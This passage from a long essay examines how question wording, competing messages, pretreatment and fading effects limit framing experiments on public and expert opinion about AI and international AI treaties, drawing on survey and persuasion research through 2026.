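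Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions can also make people's answers change over time. Someone with a firm view of every possible AI treaty may still answer inconsistently if "international cooperation" makes them think of inspections one year and a research exchange the next. When Achen allowed for this kind of error, he found that opinions were much more stable.

In 1992 John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a theory that lies between these two. They argued that people have many thoughts about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer survey questions by averaging whichever come to mind. When Zaller and Feldman asked respondents what they had been thinking about, many mentioned points on both sides.

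A simplified version of the theory shows what follows from it. Imagine someone with a large store of thoughts about a joint AI project, 60% of them favorable. She recalls three at random and goes with the majority, so the chance that she supports the project is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%

If a pollster asks her again next month, she will give the same answer only 54% of the time, even though her views have not changed. If she has just read a paragraph that puts one favorable thought in her mind, she will oppose the project only when both of the other thoughts are unfavorable, so the chance of support rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The table compares her with someone whose thoughts are 90% favorable.

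| Thoughts that come to mind | Support if 60% of thoughts are favorable | Support if 90% are favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 65% | 97% |
| One favorable, two at random | 84% | 99% |
| One unfavorable, two at random | 36% | 81% |
| One of each, one at random | 60% | 90% |

Reading a favorable paragraph instead of an unfavorable one raises the first person's chance of support by 48 percentage points and the second person's by 18. People with mixed thoughts should therefore give unstable answers and respond strongly to wording.

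Experiments suggest that the order in which people think of reasons affects their choices. Query theory holds that people consider reasons for one option and then for the other, and that the first set makes the second harder to recall. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that changing the order reduces the effect of a frame on choices from *d* = 0.92 to *d* = 0.39, so more than half of the effect seems to depend on what people think of first. The studies mostly tested choices such as whether to gamble or whether to wait for a reward, and opinions on treaties may work differently.

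If Zaller and Feldman are right, reading a paragraph about AI just before a survey question should have a large effect on people's answers. Most of the experiments have found small effects, so something must be limiting the paragraph's influence.

### Competing messages

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 political framing experiments, which had 64,083 participants in total. The average effect was *d* = 0.41 on attitudes and 0.47 on emotions, but 0.11 on behavior. When people also received a competing frame, the effect was 0.18. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who received a frame would score above the comparison group's average at *d* = 0.41, and 57% at *d* = 0.18.

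The clearest effect in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment with news articles was about 0.15, well below the average effect on attitudes and close to the effect found for competing frames. Readers may have thought of opposing arguments themselves, based on what they already knew about China or military spending.

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued in 2004 that most framing experiments exaggerate the power of elites because participants hear only one side, which seldom happens in politics. In their own experiments, on help for the poor and on a rally by an extremist group, the participants who heard both sides mostly chose the position that fitted their existing principles, as though the two frames had canceled out.

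Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in 2007 that when frames competed, a strong one could prevail over a weak one even if people encountered the weak one more often. Two strong frames tended to offset each other. The researchers counted a frame as strong if people in a separate test had found it persuasive, whether or not it was a good argument. This makes the theory hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows which arguments about an AI treaty are strong until someone has tested them.

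Battiston and colleagues' results closely fit the idea that opposing messages cancel out. Their pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, and their optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. Together these effects add up to a rise of 4.1 points, and their balanced statement raised demand by 4.0. Bingaman and colleagues' participants who read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence about AI ended up very close to the control group. Testing a treaty campaign's message alone therefore shows what effect it could have if nobody replied to it.

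### Messages people have already heard

Pretreatment is exposure to a message in ordinary life before the experiment. If a share *e* of the control group has already heard the message and responded to it, and hearing it again adds nothing, then

measured effect = (1 − *e*) × full effect

Suppose a message moves people by 0.5 points the first time they hear it and has no further effect when repeated. If 70% of an experiment's participants heard it last month, the average effect will be only 0.15 points. That correctly measures the effect of one more exposure, but it would be wrong to conclude that the message never mattered.

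Druckman and Thomas Leeper drew attention to this problem in 2012 with two studies, one in which they controlled what participants had heard earlier and one in which that depended on outside events. In both, the earlier exposure affected what the experiment could detect. The researchers also distinguished people who keep responding to new messages from people who keep their first opinion. Averaging the two groups together can make it look as if everyone was slightly persuaded.

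Tests of American campaign advertising are consistent with pretreatment, in which earlier exposure to similar information leaves a message with less effect. In 2018 and 2020, campaigns on the Democratic side tested 617 video advertisements in randomized survey experiments. The average advertisement shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Voters already knew a lot about Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and often much less about a candidate for the House. But presidential preferences may also be firmer for other reasons, such as party loyalty, so the pattern does not prove that earlier exposure was responsible.

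Among messages about AI, those about a race with China should be the most affected by pretreatment. Gallup found that most Americans already believed a global race was under way, so they would learn little from an article announcing one. An argument that few people have met, such as how inspectors could detect a secret training run, should be able to change opinions more. Researchers could test this by comparing familiar and unfamiliar arguments, and by checking whether the familiar ones work better on people who rarely follow the news.

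### Fading effects

Even when a message changes people's attitudes, the effect may not last long. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the thought it put in people's minds becomes just one among many again. In the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized when and how heavily about $2 million of the incumbent Rick Perry's advertising ran in different parts of the state. They found that the ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week.

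Some effects fade even when people see the message repeatedly. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people to play a game in small groups, usually of five. In each of five rounds, players received ten tokens and decided how many to contribute towards preventing a flood. If the group reached an average of six tokens each, players kept the rest, which were worth real money. If not, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept that round.

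In some groups, players made a first choice, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then change it. The researchers instructed the assistant to encourage either larger or smaller contributions. Some versions adapted their arguments to whether the player seemed cooperative or individualistic in an earlier test. Other groups read a fixed message in favor of contributing, and a control group got neither.

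| Condition | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group met the target, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| Fixed cooperative message | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| Cooperative assistant | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| Cooperative assistant, adapted | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| Selfish assistant | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| Selfish assistant, adapted | 5.41 | 2.04 |

The effect of the cooperative prompts was clearest in the first round and then faded, while the selfish prompts reduced contributions in all five rounds. Players may have begun to rely on experience instead of the assistant's advice. By the second round they had seen how much their group contributed, and their later contributions depended partly on earlier contributions and on whether the group had succeeded. Forgetting cannot explain the fading, because players got a new prompt every round.

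The experiment by Møller and colleagues was not an even test of their worry that selfish behavior is easier to entrench than cooperation. The selfish assistant typically asked players to give two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one asked for about one more. The cooperative assistant also had less room to improve results, because control groups already averaged slightly more than the six tokens they needed and anything above that target was wasted. Falling below the target could wipe out everyone's earnings and give players a reason to distrust the group next time. In a fairer test, the assistants would ask for equally large changes, and the target would be one that control groups miss about half the time.

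The players were making decisions about tokens within minutes, and the AI was advising them, whereas a treaty would govern AI. Still, if the result carries over to AI treaties, appeals to cooperate would matter most before countries have worked together. After that, public support would depend more on whether the other members had kept the agreement.

### Existing values

People also judge a message by the values they already hold. Across 702 experiments, messages that matched people's goals, needs or values were more persuasive than others, with an average correlation of 0.20 (a *d* of about 0.4). An appeal to protect American workers and an appeal to shared humanity may therefore attract different people to the same treaty.

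Values can also lead people to respond to a message by reaffirming their existing loyalties. Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. As *Framing Effects* summarizes it, voters who saw a frame or a party cue became more attached to the side they already favored, regardless of which side the frame or cue supported. Most laboratory studies use issues that participants care little about, so they may overstate the effect of framing in real political disputes.

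Small average effects in research on attitudes toward AI should not be attributed by default to opposite reactions in different political camps, although such reactions can cancel out in an average. In experiments with American presidential advertisements, effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents, so the small average was not the result of large opposing reactions among these groups.

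### Messages that work once

Advice on persuasion often recommends one kind of message over another, such as stories over statistics or losses over gains. Across 1,149 experiments on thirty such choices, with about 280,000 participants, the average advantage of one kind over the other was typically a correlation of only about 0.10, or a *d* of 0.2. These figures measure the difference between two messages, so both may have been persuasive.

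The advantage also varied widely between studies. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in the next similar study should fall. The typical interval ran from −0.16 to 0.37, and 28 of the 30 intervals included both positive and negative values. Based on these figures, the kind of message that usually does better would do worse about one time in five. Specifying the audience or the topic hardly narrowed the range.

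Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, found the same in British politics. They wrote arguments of 14 types, such as appeals to authority and comparisons with other countries, for both sides of 12 policy issues, and showed the resulting 336 arguments to respondents in pairs. On average, appeals to authority were among the strongest types, and personal attacks and metaphors were the weakest. But persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same type than between types, and some appeals to authority were among the least persuasive arguments.

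The effects of the campaign advertisements were no easier to predict. The standard deviation of their true effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% more or less effective than average. Their tone, messenger and use of facts explained little of this variation, and features associated with larger effects in 2018 were not associated with them in 2020. In a review of persuasion research, Druckman describes a fragmented field "with few generalizable findings".

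Zhang and Dafoe's article quoting Stephen Hawking was one of countless possible messages about common humanity. Suppose that such messages raise support for cooperation by 0.10 points on average, and that their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15. About a quarter of them would then reduce support. A researcher who tests only one could easily pick one of those, and a larger sample would only measure that one message more precisely. Averaging several messages reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of message:

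uncertainty = 0.15 / √(number of messages)

The uncertainty that comes from the choice of message is 0.15 points when a study tests one message and 0.05 when it tests nine. Two teams that each test one message about shared danger can therefore get opposite results even if neither made a mistake.

Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment, in which the arguments that people had rated more persuasive did more to change other people's attitudes. This suggests that researchers can learn something about persuasion from judgments like those Trippenbach and colleagues collected when they asked Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages about AI risk.

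### When a few words matter a great deal

Changing a question's wording can have much larger effects than these. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, has asked one random part of its sample about spending on "welfare" and another about spending on "assistance to the poor". In the 1980s, about a quarter said the country spent too little on welfare, while more than six in ten said it spent too little on assistance to the poor.

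Question wording can affect experts' answers too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly chosen half of the researchers were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. The other half were given future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the probability by each date. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's gave a 50% chance within 34 years.

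The gap was wider still between tasks and occupations. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to framing, because the questions differed in other ways. Researchers asked about occupations had first considered four specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, the gap appeared in all three of the team's surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

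In a more extreme case, Karger and colleagues (2023) used different question formats to ask college graduates how large the existential risks from AI are. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by a factor of almost a million and were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds.

Expertise only partly reduces the effect of how a question is asked, because an AI researcher can know a lot about neural networks without ever having chosen a date for full automation. The researcher has to come up with a number on the spot and relies partly on cues in the question. For example, a list of dates that ends 50 years away may make 50 years seem like a reasonable forecast. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts and weight both equally.

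The word "welfare" probably works differently, by changing what people are judging. It brings to mind particular programs and, for many Americans, people who could work but don't, while "assistance to the poor" describes a need. A person may sincerely want more assistance to the poor and less welfare.

In both cases, people encounter the wording as they answer and can't answer without using it. Changing answers with a persuasive message is harder because people have to read it, believe it, remember it and give it more weight than everything else they know about the subject. Each person in these experiments also sees only one version of the question, so there is no competing frame. In the sampling model, a question can determine which store of thoughts people draw from, rather than just adding one thought to it as a message does.

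Some changes in wording have little effect on answers. When Grace and colleagues added work on bias to the examples in their definition of AI safety research, it made no detectable difference to how highly researchers wanted to prioritize safety research (*d* = −0.03). The subject and the answer options stayed the same. Replacing "a treaty" with "an agreement" in a poll might likewise change answers little, but replacing it with "foreign inspections of American companies" would probably change them a lot.

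### Has the news of 2026 made opinions firmer?

By September 2026, Americans had heard AI company employees warn of human extinction and seen their president rename the technology. All this news may have helped people settle on an opinion. Or it may have exposed them to every familiar argument without settling anything. Both would make a familiar message look weak in an experiment, so other tests have to tell them apart:

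| Test | If opinions are firmer | If people have only heard more |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again a month later | Answers agree more often than they used to | Answers agree no more often |
| Change the question's wording | Smaller effect than before | About the same effect |
| Show a familiar argument | Small effect | Small effect |
| Show an unfamiliar argument | Small effect | Larger effect |

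The first test requires a panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly. Surveys that draw a new sample each time can't replace it, because people who chose their answers by tossing a coin would still split about 50 to 50 every year, and the result would look stable.

Repeated questions can still show whether overall opinion moves. In 2016, AI researchers forecast that machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, but a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Forecasts of what would follow such machines hardly changed over the same period. In all three surveys, the median researcher saw a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of their arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. Part of this stability may come from people's preference for round numbers.

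There is less evidence about the general public. Pollsters have asked many questions about AI but have seldom repeated them in the same words. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, and still named a lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in the field. The University of Maryland did ask about the same five domestic AI proposals in 2024 and 2025, and support fell by only about one point on average, but both surveys came before the events of 2026.

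The limited evidence from 2026 fits greater exposure better than firmer opinions. In the September polls, support for stopping AI differed greatly depending on whether people could also choose to slow it down, and 22% of Americans in the Politico poll did not know whether they wanted a pause. This evidence is weak because people with firm opinions can still switch to an option they prefer when a pollster offers one. Pollsters could get stronger evidence cheaply by asking the people they interviewed in September exactly the same question again.
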